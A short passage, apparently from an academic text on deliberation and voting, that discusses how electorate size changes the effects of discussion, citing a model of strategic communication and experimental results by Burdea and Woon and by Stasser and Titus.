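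Conflicts of interest may also do more damage in large groups. In *Deliberation and Voting*, Odora models voters who agree about the right choice in some situations and disagree in others, and proves that truthful communication is never an equilibrium once the electorate is large enough. This result is about what voters tell each other, so it gives no reason to doubt evidence that anybody can check.

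Which experimental effects matter also depends on the number of voters. On Burdea and Woon's hard statements, discussion raised the accuracy of single votes from 33% to 44%. That was a large benefit for groups of five, but a majority of 1,001 independent voters would almost always be wrong at either figure, because both are below one half. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, by contrast, giving everybody the full information changed which candidate was most popular. Before any discussion, 61% of students preferred B when everybody's partial information favoured him, and 67% of fully informed students preferred A. A large electorate with the same preferences would almost certainly elect B in the first case and A in the second, even without discussion.
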